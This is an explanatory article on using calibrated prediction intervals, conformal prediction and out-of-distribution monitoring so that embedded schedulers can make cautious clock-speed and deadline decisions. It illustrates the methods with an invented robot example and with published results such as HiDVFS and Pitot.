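# Calibrated uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection for conservative decisions in embedded systems

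## What does it mean for an embedded system to act on its own uncertainty?

An embedded system is a computer built into a device, with fixed limits on time, memory and energy. Anti-lock brakes, insulin pumps and warehouse robots contain one. *A comprehensive survey of industry practice in real-time systems* (Akesson, Nasri and colleagues, 2021) describes systems that range from simple control loops on microcontrollers to networks of cooperating computers, and that are used in aircraft, cars, consumer electronics, factories and medical equipment.

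Many embedded systems now rely on learned predictions, such as how long the next task will take, how hot the chip will get, or where an obstacle is. Each prediction is usually a single number with no estimate of its error. A system acts on its own uncertainty when it estimates that error, checks whether the estimate applies to the present case, and uses both results in deciding what to do next. For example, it might raise its clock speed, drive more slowly or stop.

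### Jobs, deadlines and clock speed

Software on such a device runs as a stream of jobs. A job is one execution of a task, such as one pass of an object detector over one camera image, and its deadline is when it must finish. Missing a hard deadline counts as a failure, while missing a soft one reduces quality. Lipari and Palopoli (2015) argue that this distinction is less sharp than the traditional classification suggests, and that many systems once treated as hard should be re-examined. Both kinds of deadline depend on how quickly the physical situation changes. A car at 40 km/h covers about 1.1 m in 100 ms, and *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) takes 100 ms as the limit for driving functions in city traffic.

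To meet deadlines, designers traditionally start from the worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long a program can run on given hardware. They reserve that much time for every job and check that the reservations fit.

Running a processor more slowly does not always save energy. Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) lets software change a processor's speed and supply voltage during operation. A lower setting draws less power and gives off less heat, but the job takes longer, and energy is power multiplied by time. *HiDVFS* (Pivezhandi, Saifullah and Jannesari, 2026) compared clock settings over 42 workloads on small computer boards. The lowest clock used about five times as much energy as the highest on a Jetson TX2 and about three times as much on a RubikPi, because the boards stayed busy much longer. It also missed every deadline. On the TX2, the fixed setting that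 used the least energy was an intermediate one, at 8% less than the top speed. On the RubikPi, the top speed used the least. Slowing the clock lowered the temperature by half a degree on the TX2 and by between four and five degrees on the RubikPi.

Choosing well can still save energy. For each workload, Pivezhandi and colleagues picked the lowest-energy combination of clock speed and processor cores that met the deadline, and this used 15 to 18% less energy than always running at full speed. They chose afterwards, from recorded run times, but a device has to choose before it runs the workload, so it needs a prediction.

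### Why a fixed worst case is expensive

Liu and colleagues measured the running time of LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings. It averaged 82 ms, and more than 95% of runs finished in under 160 ms, but the longest took 340 ms. A scheduler that reserves 340 ms for every run leaves more than 180 ms unused on most of them. A run could still take longer than that, because 340 ms is only the longest time the team observed.

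Worst-case run times are even harder to estimate when neural networks share a processor. *DARIS* (2025), which presents a scheduler for several networks on one graphics chip, reports that contention between them makes worst-case estimates overly conservative. Running one network at a time restores predictability but reduces throughput. DARIS instead uses the longest recent run time as its forecast and accepts soft deadlines as the tradeoff.

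Much of the variation has causes that software can observe. Liu and colleagues locked the clock at its highest speed and shut down other user programs, but run times still varied with the scene. In four of five object detectors, the time spent on the last processing stage correlated with the number of detected objects at 0.91 or above (0.43 for the fifth, YOLOv3). *GraphPerf-RT* (Pivezhandi, Banisharif and colleagues, 2025) also attributes a three- to fivefold variation in execution time to clock speed, temperature and competing programs. Its neural network, trained on data from 73,920 runs across three boards, predicts run time from the program's structure and the chip's state in 2 to 7 ms.

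A forecast of this kind can adapt to changes in the scene and the temperature, which a fixed reservation can't, so researchers increasingly use learned predictors where deadlines are soft. They are less suitable where deadlines are hard. HiDVFS, for example, presents its time bounds as calibrated intervals and disclaims any hard guarantee.

A forecast that is too high makes the device waste energy or refuse work it could have done, while one that is too low makes the scheduler pick too slow a clock, so the job finishes late. *ZeroDVFS* (2026), which presents a scheduler that uses a large language model to characterise programs, describes how the second error could occur: the language model mischaracterises a program, the predictor forecasts good performance at a low clock speed, the scheduler selects that speed, and the job misses its deadline with no mechanism for recovery. The paper gives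 this as a weakness of the design and reports no measured case.

One task's clock setting can also delay other tasks. On a Jetson Orin NX, the processor cores are split into two groups, each sharing one clock. Pivezhandi and colleagues deliberately placed a low-priority program, running at the minimum speed, in the same group as an urgent task with about 10 ms of work and a deadline of 15.1 ms. The urgent task's average response time rose to 183 ms and it missed every deadline, despite having the highest priority on the system. Even an accurate forecast for the urgent task would not have helped, because the low-priority program's clock setting applied to both.

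### A robot with a 50 ms deadline

In this invented example, a mobile robot runs an obstacle detector every 100 ms, and each run has a deadline of 50 ms. Before each run, a learned model predicts how long the detector will take at each of three clock speeds.

| Clock speed | Predicted run time | Time left before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 44 ms | 6 ms |
| Medium | 36 ms | 14 ms |
| High | 29 ms | 21 ms |

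We assume that a lower speed setting uses less energy per run on this robot. The HiDVFS measurements show that this is false on some boards, so a real designer would have to check it. Based on the predictions alone, the scheduler should choose the low speed, since 44 ms is below 50 ms.

Whether that choice is sensible depends on how often the detector runs more than 6 ms over its forecast, which the table doesn't show, and on the consequences of a late result. After one late result, the robot steers by a slightly older picture, which reduces the quality of its steering. Several in a row could make it hit a shelf, so in that case the deadline seems closer to hard than soft.

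### Two questions about two predictions

The developers can estimate how wrong this prediction might be by running the detector on images that they kept out of training and recording the differences between predicted and actual times.

A record of past errors cannot show whether the present case resembles the cases in which those errors were measured. Suppose the robot's run-time forecasts were within 5 ms on nearly every run during a month in an office corridor, and it then rolls into a trade fair with forty people in view. The 5 ms figure is still correct for the corridor, but it may not hold at the fair. Checking whether a scene is familiar cannot replace an error estimate either, because a scene may look ordinary while another program on the same chip makes run times erratic.

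Both questions apply to each of the robot's two predictions, one about time and one about the world. In *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026) distinguish temporal predictability (perception finishes within the anticipated time) from functional predictability (it covers the traffic scene accurately and completely). Improving one can worsen the other. When they cut processing from 30 images per second to 5, the share of objects detected dropped during two stretches of driving, one in which the car was steering sharply and one in which pedestrians were walking close by.

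An experiment with artificial rain suggests that a network's run time can improve while its perception gets worse. Liu, Wang and Shi rendered rain into a set of street images and timed two networks on them. Between no rain and 200 mm per hour, the average run time of the object detector Faster R-CNN fell from 321 to 309 ms, and that of the lane detector PINet fell from 229 to 190 ms. Run times also varied less. The networks were faster because they found fewer candidate objects and lanes to process. Liu and colleagues did not report accuracy for the rainy images, but the rain was added to existing scenes and removed no cars from them, so the networks probably missed some objects or lanes.

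For the robot, the two questions and the two predictions give four separate worries (again, as an illustration).

| | Run time of the detector | Obstacles in front of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong might the prediction be? | Another program competes for memory and adds several milliseconds | A box reported at 2 m stands at 1.7 m |
| Does the case resemble the earlier ones? | The chip is hotter than in any recorded run | The robot faces a glass wall, and the training images contained none |

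### Noise and ignorance

Researchers usually divide the sources of prediction error into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes it as the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true probability of every outcome given the inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and it should shrink with more training data. In run-time prediction, Pivezhandi and colleagues attribute the noise to the operating system's scheduling and to interference from other programs.

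The robot's detector might take 41 ms on one run and 46 ms on the next, even when the timing model's inputs are identical. More recordings of the same kind will not remove that difference. A forecast for a scene with forty people, however, may be poor because the training data held only a handful of crowded scenes, and more recordings of such scenes would help.

The division between noise and ignorance depends on the inputs, because noise is irreducible only for a given set of them. If the robot also measured memory traffic before each run, part of the gap between 41 and 46 ms would become predictable. But adding an input can also increase ignorance. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a second input reduces noise by separating two overlapping classes, but increases ignorance by spreading the same data over a larger space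 with more gaps.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that the two-way split is too simple for machine learning. Researchers have used "epistemic" for quantities based on density, information and variance, which need not agree. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead start with the decision. They specify the loss from each action under each outcome, find the action with the lowest expected loss under the model's predictions, and use that expected loss as the measure of uncertainty. If the action is to predict a number and the loss is squared error, this measure is the variance. The robot's losses differ from squared error because a 5 ms forecast error hardly matters at 30 ms but matters a great deal at 47 ms.

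They also consider it misleading to claim, as is common, that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty stays constant. The formulas in GraphPerf-RT give some reason for this doubt. The network outputs parameters α, β and ν, from which it computes aleatoric uncertainty as β/(α − 1) and epistemic uncertainty as β/(ν(α − 1)). The two differ only by the factor ν, which the design keeps above 1, so the epistemic value is always smaller than the aleatoric one, however unfamiliar the input. A value labelled "epistemic" may still be useful for ranking cases, but the label alone is no reason to treat it as a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

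### Calibrated and still too wide

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Where only underestimation is dangerous, as with run times, a one-sided interval that gives just an upper bound is enough. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. An interval is calibrated if its actual coverage matches the stated probability. One way to calibrate intervals is conformal prediction, which sets their width from errors on held-out data.

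An interval that contains the true value more often than its stated probability is conservative rather than calibrated. The intervals in GraphPerf-RT contained the true value in 99.9% of cases at a stated 95%, so they missed about once in 1,000 cases where users would expect 50 misses. This favors safety, but the intervals are wider than the stated probability requires, and a scheduler gives up clock speed because of the extra width.

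A calibrated interval can still be too wide to be useful. Two hypothetical forecasters for the robot both predict 44, 36 and 29 ms for the next image. On 1,000 earlier images, the actual time exceeded forecaster A's prediction by more than 24 ms in 50 runs, and forecaster B's by more than 5 ms in 50 runs. To get a 95% upper bound, A therefore adds 24 ms to each prediction and B adds 5 ms.

| Clock speed | Prediction | Upper bound of A | Upper bound of B |
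|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 44 ms | 68 ms | 49 ms |
| Medium | 36 ms | 60 ms | 41 ms |
| High | 29 ms | 53 ms | 34 ms |

Both forecasters are calibrated on these images, with 950 of 1,000 runs inside the bound. Under A, no clock speed meets the 50 ms deadline, so a cautious scheduler could never run the detector. Under B, all three speeds meet it, and the robot can choose the one that uses the least energy.

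A forecaster's upper bounds can have exactly 95% coverage and contain no information about the detector. For example, the forecaster could give a bound of one hour on 19 images out of 20, chosen at random, and a bound of zero on the twentieth.

The contrast between A and B also appears on real boards, in a milder form. Pivezhandi, Saifullah and Jannesari built 90% upper bounds on response time, and coverage was 89.7% on the Jetson TX2 and 91.1% on the Orin NX. This coverage required a margin of 0.59 s on the TX2 and 0.20 s on the Orin NX. The TX2 margin was longer than the average workload took on that board at top speed, 0.36 s. The predictor was weaker on the TX2, and a single margin had to cover workloads whose lengths spanned three orders of magnitude. Reports therefore have to give coverage and width together, and for a scheduler, width matters when it determines whether a job still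 fits before its deadline.

### Unfamiliar inputs, monitors and fallbacks

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the training and calibration data. The calibration data are the held-out cases that the developers used to compute the interval's width. Distribution shift is the same kind of difference between whole datasets, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night.

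Both differ from leaving the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is specified to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains the difference with traffic signs. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may never have learned the sign because only a few training images showed it. Training can also fail to teach the model a particular sign even when the data was adequate. A written specification can rule out the Chinese sign, but it can't show that the model hasn't learned the rare European one. The robot's glass wall is the same sort of problem if the robot's specification is only "indoor corridors".

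A runtime monitor is a component that checks inputs, predictions or system state for such cases during operation and can raise an alarm. The system then needs a fallback, a simpler or more cautious behaviour to switch to when it cannot trust the main function. The right fallback depends on which prediction is in doubt. If the robot's chip is hotter than in any recorded run, the high clock speed may be a reasonable response. If the problem is a glass wall, a faster processor does not help, and the robot should slow down or stop.

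## How is a prediction interval built, and what does its coverage promise?

Split conformal prediction uses one of the larger errors on held-out cases as a safety margin for every new forecast. Angelopoulos and Bates (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021) call it the most widely used version of conformal prediction. The original version retrains the model for every candidate answer, which Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, 2026) consider infeasible for modern neural networks.

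### A margin from 199 runs

Suppose the robot's developers keep 199 detector runs out of training (all figures for the robot are again invented). For each run they subtract the predicted time from the actual time, so a positive error means the run took longer than forecast. They sort the errors from smallest to largest. The 190th error is 10 ms, so they add 10 ms to every future forecast. The forecasts of 44, 36 and 29 ms become upper bounds of 54, 46 and 39 ms, so the low clock speed no longer meets the 50 ms deadline.

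The rank of the error to use is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the share of misses that the developers accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 199 and α = 0.05, this gives 200 × 0.95 = 190.

The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new run along with the n calibration runs. With 100 calibration runs and a 95% target, it selects the 96th smallest error, because the 95th would give coverage of only 95/101, or 94.1%.

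### Why the bound holds for any model

Suppose we sort the error of the next run together with the 199 calibration errors. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, the new error is equally likely to land in any of the 200 places. The new run exceeds the bound only if its error is larger than the 190th smallest calibration error, which puts it in one of the last 10 places. The probability of a miss is therefore 10/200, or 5%.

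Ties between errors can only raise the coverage. Rounding up the rank can raise it too, but by less than 1/(n + 1) if the errors are continuous.

This argument holds for any model, but a poor one, like forecaster A, gets a larger margin. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the interval's usefulness depends on the score, the measure of error that the developers sort. Here the score is actual minus predicted time.

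The argument depends on exchangeability. Training runs can't serve as calibration runs, because the model was fitted to them and its errors on them tend to be smaller than on new ones. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool of recordings, even though these are not independent. Successive images from one drive usually aren't exchangeable, because the scene and the chip temperature drift. If the developers shuffle a month of recordings before setting 199 aside, the guarantee covers other runs from the same month, but not necessarily runs from the month after. Weighted and adaptive versions of conformal prediction are designed to handle such changes.

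### What the 95% is an average over

The 5% in this argument is a probability over the draw of both the calibration runs and the new run. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. But the developers calibrate once and ship the robot with the resulting margin. If their 199 runs happened to be easy, the margin is too small for as long as the robot uses it.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how much the true coverage of a bound varies from one calibration set to another. If the cases are independent and the errors are continuous, this coverage follows a beta distribution, whatever the model. With 199 calibration cases and a stated coverage of 95%, the distribution is Beta(190, 10), which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets therefore give coverage below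 95%, and about one in ten gives coverage below 93%. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

More calibration data makes coverage vary less from one calibration set to the next, but hardly changes the average. Lindemann and colleagues simulated a robot with noisy position sensors and repeated the whole procedure 500 times for each calibration size, testing one new case each time. With stated coverage of 95%, the bound held in 96.3% of repetitions with 100 calibration cases, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Differences of this size are about what chance would produce in 500 repetitions.

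Developers who want assurance that their own calibration set gives the stated coverage can use a higher rank. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives an exact condition based on the binomial distribution. By this condition, taking the robot's 194th smallest error instead of the 190th gives at least 95% coverage for about 94% of calibration sets. The paper also gives a simpler but much cruder formula, which adds √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) to the stated coverage, where n is the number of calibration runs and β is the accepted risk that the calibration set gives less than the stated coverage. For 199 runs and β = 0.1, the formula raises 95% to 102.6%, which no margin can achieve. With the same β and stated coverage, it needs more than 460 runs to give a finite margin.

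High coverage also needs a large calibration set because a small one can't give a finite bound. If the formula for the rank gives a number above n, the number of calibration cases, no recorded error is large enough and the only valid bound is infinite. A finite bound requires n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which is at least 19 cases for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

With exactly 999 cases, the margin is the largest error in the set. This bound's miss rate is 0.1% on average, but in about one calibration set in seven it is more than twice that. The robot runs its detector ten times a second, so it could record 999 runs in 100 seconds. But those runs would all share one scene and one chip temperature, so they would be a poor substitute for 999 runs from separate occasions.

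### Why no bound can promise 95% for every input

Even with a lucky calibration set, the 95% coverage is an average over cases. Suppose crowded scenes, where a late result matters most, make up 10% of the robot's runs. The bound can fail in 32% of crowded scenes and 2% of the others and still have 95% coverage, because the overall miss rate is 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. Vovk gives a similar example, in which a predictor at the 5% level errs for 10% of men and no women.

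Ideally, coverage would be 95% for each exact input, meaning each combination of scene, temperature and other running programs. This is conditional coverage, and Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data. An exact input, such as a particular image at a chip temperature of 61.37 °C, almost never occurs twice, so the calibration set contains no run with it. The 199 recorded runs would look the same whether the detector takes 45 ms or 450 ms on that input. A method that guarantees coverage under every possible distribution therefore has to allow for 450 ms and, by the same reasoning, for any longer time. Vovk shows that for inputs that almost never repeat, a predictor with 95% conditional coverage must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 95%.

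The result has limits. If the developers assume that run time changes smoothly with temperature, they can use runs at 61 and 62 °C to estimate run time at 61.37 °C. Vovk mentions that finite intervals with conditional coverage exist under a linear model with normally distributed noise. He also exempts inputs that recur. The robot has only three clock speeds, so its developers could collect hundreds of runs at each.

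Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, look for guarantees between average coverage and coverage for each individual case. The most practical compromise is coverage within groups. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) calls methods that provide it Mondrian conformal predictors. The developers sort the calibration runs into groups, such as crowded and uncrowded, and compute a separate margin for each. The argument about equally likely places then applies inside each group, so every group gets its own 95% coverage. If the robot moves to a busier building where half the scenes are crowded, both margins remain valid as long as the scenes in each group resemble that group's calibration scenes.

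Splitting the runs into groups leaves less data for each margin. If only 19 of the 199 runs were crowded, the margin for crowds is the largest of 19 errors. Splitting further by clock speed would leave some groups with too few runs for any finite bound. Developers also have to choose the groups in advance, so a group that nobody thought of gets no guarantee. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists a more flexible alternative, in which the coverage must hold after weighting the cases by a chosen function of the input, such as the number of people in view.

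### Margins that change with the input

A fixed margin of 10 ms is too wide when a corridor is empty and too narrow when it is crowded. The HiDVFS measurements showed how poorly one margin works for both short and long workloads. Conformalized quantile regression addresses this by training the model to predict a high quantile of the run time instead of its average.

Training uses pinball loss, which penalizes underestimates and overestimates unequally. For the 95% quantile, each millisecond of underestimation adds 0.95 to the penalty and each millisecond of overestimation adds 0.05. Raising the prediction by a millisecond therefore reduces the penalty by 0.95 for every run above the prediction and adds 0.05 for every run below. These changes balance when 5% of runs lie above the prediction. A well-trained model predicts a value far above the average time in crowded scenes, where run times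 vary widely, and only slightly above it in an empty corridor.

The learned quantile may still be wrong, so the developers calibrate it as before. They subtract the predicted quantile from the actual time in each of the 199 runs, sort the differences, and add the 190th smallest to every prediction. If the model was too cautious, this difference is negative and the bounds come down. The correction is the same for all inputs, but the bound is still higher in crowds because the predicted quantile is higher there. The coverage guarantee still holds only on average. Angelopoulos and Bates note that quantile regression also approaches conditional coverage as the amount of data grows, but this result doesn't guarantee conditional coverage with 199 runs.

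Another approach keeps the ordinary forecast and adds an estimate of its spread, σ, for each input. Many developers train a network to output a mean and a standard deviation, assuming normally distributed errors. For a one-sided 95% bound, they then add 1.645σ to the mean. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that σ may be unreliable even with unlimited data, because real errors usually aren't normal.

Rescaling on held-out data repairs this. The developers divide each calibration error by the σ for that run, sort the ratios, and use the 190th smallest in place of 1.645. If that ratio is 2.5, the margin is 5 ms in a corridor where σ is 2 ms and 15 ms in a crowd where σ is 6 ms. If every σ was too small by the same factor, the new multiplier corrects the problem completely. If σ is large for the wrong inputs, rescaling still gives 95% coverage on average, but the margins are too wide for some inputs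 and too narrow for others.

In *Conformal Prediction Based Confidence for Latency Estimation of DNN Accelerators*, Wess, Schnöll and colleagues (2024) applied rescaled intervals to the run time of neural networks on three embedded boards, the Jetson Xavier, i.MX93 and i.MX8M+. Their forecaster predicts each layer's run time and adds up the results, with average errors of 6.9%, 5.7% and 9.2% respectively. They tried several estimates of σ. One used the distance from a layer's settings to the nearest settings in the benchmark data, and its intervals widened towards the edge of that data.

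The intervals were especially wide for the networks MobileNetV1 and InceptionV4, for which some of the forecasts were poor. The benchmarks had omitted layer settings that these forecasts needed. Far outside the data, the intervals could extend to negative run times, and Wess and colleagues advise reading such intervals only as a sign of missing data. A scheduler could not use any of the intervals as a deadline bound, because the team trained the forecaster on the median of repeated measurements. The intervals therefore describe how far the forecast may be from the typical run time and leave out the variation between runs.

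### Ensembles, dropout and evidential regression

An ensemble estimates spread from how much the forecasts of several copies of the same network differ. Developers train each copy from different starting weights or on a different resample of the data. The forecasts tend to differ more where training data was scarce.

Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with one network. The software runs the same input through the network several times, each time setting a random selection of the network's internal values to zero, so the forecasts differ slightly. Schweizer and colleagues report that ensembles tend to be better calibrated in experiments but need more computing and memory.

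Both methods mainly measure uncertainty that comes from limited data. If the robot's detector takes anywhere from 41 to 46 ms on similar inputs, five well-trained copies of the timing model may all predict 44 ms. A bound based only on their disagreement would then be too narrow and would often fail. Quantile regression learns the scatter in the training data but doesn't separately measure how little data it had. Schweizer and colleagues warn that its coverage can therefore degrade under distribution shift. None of these methods guarantees coverage on its own, so they all need calibration on held-out cases.

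Evidential regression is meant to estimate both noise and ignorance with a single pass through one network. It assumes that the run time for a given input is normally distributed with unknown mean μ and unknown variance σ². The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which specify a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over μ and σ². The forecast is γ. As in GraphPerf-RT, the noise is E[σ²] = β/(α − 1) and the ignorance is Var[μ] = β/(ν(α − 1)), for α above 1. The parameter ν acts like a count of imaginary earlier observations of the mean, so a larger ν means less ignorance about it.

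There is a mathematical objection to separating the two in this way. The network never observes μ or σ², only run times. Its predicted distribution for a run time is a Student's t distribution, in which β and ν appear only in the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. Different pairs of β and ν can therefore fit every observation equally well and still disagree about the source of the uncertainty. For example, with α = 3 and times in milliseconds:

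| ν | β | Noise (ms²) | Ignorance (ms²) | Total (ms²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Both rows give the same distribution of run times, so they fit the data equally well. The choice between them depends on another part of the design, such as an extra penalty during training or a limit on ν.

Evidential regression can still serve a scheduler that only needs an upper bound, because the total is the same in both rows and can be rescaled on held-out data like any other estimate of spread. The case for using the ignorance value as an alarm is much weaker, since the alarm depends entirely on how the total is split. A well-chosen penalty may make ν smaller for unfamiliar inputs, and developers can check this by experiment, but the experiment would have to include the kinds of unfamiliar input that the device will meet.

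### Conformal bounds for programs on 24 devices

Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Interference-Aware Edge Runtime Prediction with Conformal Matrix Completion*, built upper bounds on program run time. They ran 249 benchmark programs on 24 devices, from a microcontroller to desktop computers, using ten configurations of software for executing WebAssembly, a portable program format. About 80 hours of measurement produced 410,970 observations. The program ran alone in 53,637 of them and shared the device with up to three other programs in the rest. Sharing made some programs run up to 20 times slower.

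Nobody can measure every combination of programs on every device, so Huang and colleagues treat run times as a table with missing entries, where each row is a program and each column is a device with its software. Their predictor, Pitot, starts with a difficulty for each program and a speed for each device, and adds their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying them. A neural network then learns a correction for each pair and another for the slowdown that other programs cause. Pitot's average forecast error was as low as 5.2%.

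Pitot computes upper bounds on run time using conformalized quantile regression with two changes. First, it calibrates separately for each number of programs running at once, because run times become less predictable as more programs share a device. Second, it learns eight quantiles from 50% to 99% instead of only the one that matches the target coverage, calibrates each for the desired coverage, and keeps the one with the tightest bounds. In an example with 95% target coverage, the best choice was a quantile between 80% and 90%, raised by calibration. Selection and calibration should use different runs, because picking the tightest of eight bounds on the same runs that set their margins would push coverage slightly below the target.

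Huang and colleagues measure tightness by the average reserved time left unused, as a percentage of the program's actual run time. For example, a 54 ms bound on a 45 ms run leaves 9 ms unused, or 20%. In tests with target miss rates from 1% to 10%, Pitot's bounds were 44% tighter on average than those of the next best method in each test, and up to 58% tighter. The paper does not report what share of runs stayed within the bounds, so its coverage claim depends on the conformal guarantee, which assumes that the observations are exchangeable. Huang and colleagues state that this means the order of runs must not matter and the devices must not change over time.

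The data also limits what the bounds mean for a deadline. For programs running alone, each recorded time is an average over up to 50 executions, which hides the occasional slow run. The team also left out programs that failed to finish within 30 seconds, which removes some of the longest times. A 99% bound computed from these records would apply to the average time of a program that finishes within that limit, but the robot needs a bound on the single run about to start. Its developers could use the same method if they recorded individual runs and kept the slow ones.

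## How does a scheduler turn an interval into a cautious decision?

A scheduler can admit an option only if the upper bound on its run time meets the deadline, then choose the admitted option that uses the least energy. With the 10 ms margin, the robot's upper bounds (still invented) are 54, 46 and 39 ms at low, medium and high clock speeds. The scheduler therefore chooses medium to meet the 50 ms deadline, whereas it would have chosen low from the point predictions alone. If no option passes, the scheduler needs a fallback.

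At any one speed, an admitted run can be late only if it exceeds its bound, because the bound is no later than the deadline. With 95% coverage, at most 5% of all runs are therefore both admitted and late. But the share of admitted runs that finish late can be higher. Suppose that at the low speed, runs on 50 of 1,000 images would exceed their bounds, and the scheduler admits only 200 of the 1,000. If all 50 are among those 200, a quarter of the admitted runs exceed their bounds. This could happen if the timing model underestimates most when it forecasts a short run, because the scheduler admits runs with short forecasts. Choosing among several speeds can increase the share of late runs further by favouring speeds whose forecasts happen to be too low.

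### Choosing the coverage level from costs

Nothing in the rule requires 95%. The right level depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose the scheduler reserves b milliseconds for a job, each millisecond of overrun costs 19 units, and each reserved but unused millisecond costs 1 unit. Let p be the probability that the job takes longer than b. Reserving one more millisecond saves 19 units with probability p and wastes 1 unit with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile as long as 19p > 1 − p, or p > 1/20. The cheapest budget is the one that the job exceeds with probability 5%, which is the 95% quantile of its run time. In general,

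coverage = cost of underestimation / (cost of underestimation + cost of overestimation),

with both costs per millisecond. A ratio of 9 to 1 gives 90%, and 99 to 1 gives 99%. Pinball loss strikes the same balance with its weights of 0.95 and 0.05.

With a deadline, a result that is 1 ms late may cost as much as one that is 10 ms late. Suppose that any late result costs L and that the low speed saves energy worth s compared with medium. The low speed is then the better choice if

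s > L × (p_low − p_medium),

where the two probabilities are those of missing the deadline. If a late result costs 20 times the energy saved and the medium speed is almost never late, the low speed pays off only while its own probability of being late is below 5%. This is the same as requiring its 95% bound to meet the deadline, so the admission rule picks the cheaper option.

These calculations use the probability for the job at hand, but conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage. In the earlier example, a bound with 95% average coverage failed in 32% of crowded scenes, so the robot would take far more risk there than the calculations justify.

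The consequences of a late result may also change from one run to the next. Several late results in a row are more dangerous for the robot than one, so the scheduler might switch to 99% coverage after each late result. With 199 calibration runs, the margin would be the 198th smallest error. If that error is 15 ms, the bounds become 59, 51 and 44 ms, and only the high speed passes.

### HiDVFS: a conformal check on a learned scheduler

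HiDVFS uses the admission rule to check the proposals of a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. One learned component selects the clock speed and the number of cores, another picks cores by temperature, and a third sets the priorities of waiting programs. A server does the heavy computation and sends the settings to the board, which takes about 2 ms per decision.

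Pivezhandi and colleagues put two checks between the scheduler and the board. The feasibility gate tests whether enough cores are available. If C is the program's run time on one core, L its run time on all cores and D the deadline, a program with C > D needs

⌈(C − L)/(D − L)⌉ cores.

For example, it needs four when C = 10 s, L = 2 s and D = 4 s. The formula guarantees the deadline only if C and L are true upper limits, but the team used measured times. When deadlines were 10% above each workload's reference time at the fastest setting, 81% of workloads had a setting that passed the gate on the Jetson TX2, 93% on the Orin NX and 40% on the RubikPi.

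The other check, called a safety shield, is the admission rule. A small regression model predicts the response time from the number of cores, the clock speed and measurements of the program's behaviour. Split conformal prediction supplies a margin, and the board runs the setting only if the predicted time plus the margin is within the deadline. A similar bound applies to temperature. If a setting fails, the system falls back to the highest clock speed or a reserved core.

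On held-out settings, the response-time bounds had the following coverage:

| Board | Stated 90% | Stated 95% | Stated 99% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 | 89.7% | 92.9% | 96.8% | 0.59 s |
| Jetson Orin NX | 91.1% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 0.20 s |
| RubikPi | 89.3% | 95.8% | 98.2% | 0.27 s |

Pivezhandi and colleagues' 90% bounds have roughly the intended coverage, but their 99% bounds failed in 3.2%, 3.0% and 1.8% of cases instead of 1%. The team still concludes that coverage tracks the target at all three levels. It suggests the higher levels for stricter operation, where failing two or three times as often as stated would matter most.

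The margins are also large compared with the deadlines. In the team's energy comparison, each deadline is 25% above the workload's reference time. The average workload on the TX2 has a deadline of about 0.45 s, which is shorter than the margin alone, so the shield would reject every setting. Even with an exact forecast, the fastest setting passes only if the margin is no more than a quarter of the reference time. This requires a reference time of at least about 2.4 s on the TX2, 0.8 s on the Orin NX and 1.1 s on the RubikPi. A margin scaled to the expected run time would suit shorter workloads better.

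The bound applies to the expected response time at a given setting, so a single run can exceed it even when the bound is correct. Pivezhandi and colleagues describe the bound as "not a hard real-time guarantee".

They have not yet tested the shield in operation, and leave measuring the resulting rates of missed deadlines and rejected settings to later work. Their energy comparison doesn't replace that test, because they picked settings that had already met their deadlines in the recorded data, which ensured that there would be no misses. The main text nevertheless attributes the energy savings to the learned scheduler.

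An operational test would also have to include the fallback. At the top clock speed, 26% of the recorded settings on the TX2, 10% on the Orin NX and 63% on the RubikPi missed the same deadlines, because some used an unsuitable number of cores. Raising the clock is therefore safe only with a suitable core count. It would also be a poor response when the shield rejects a setting for its temperature.

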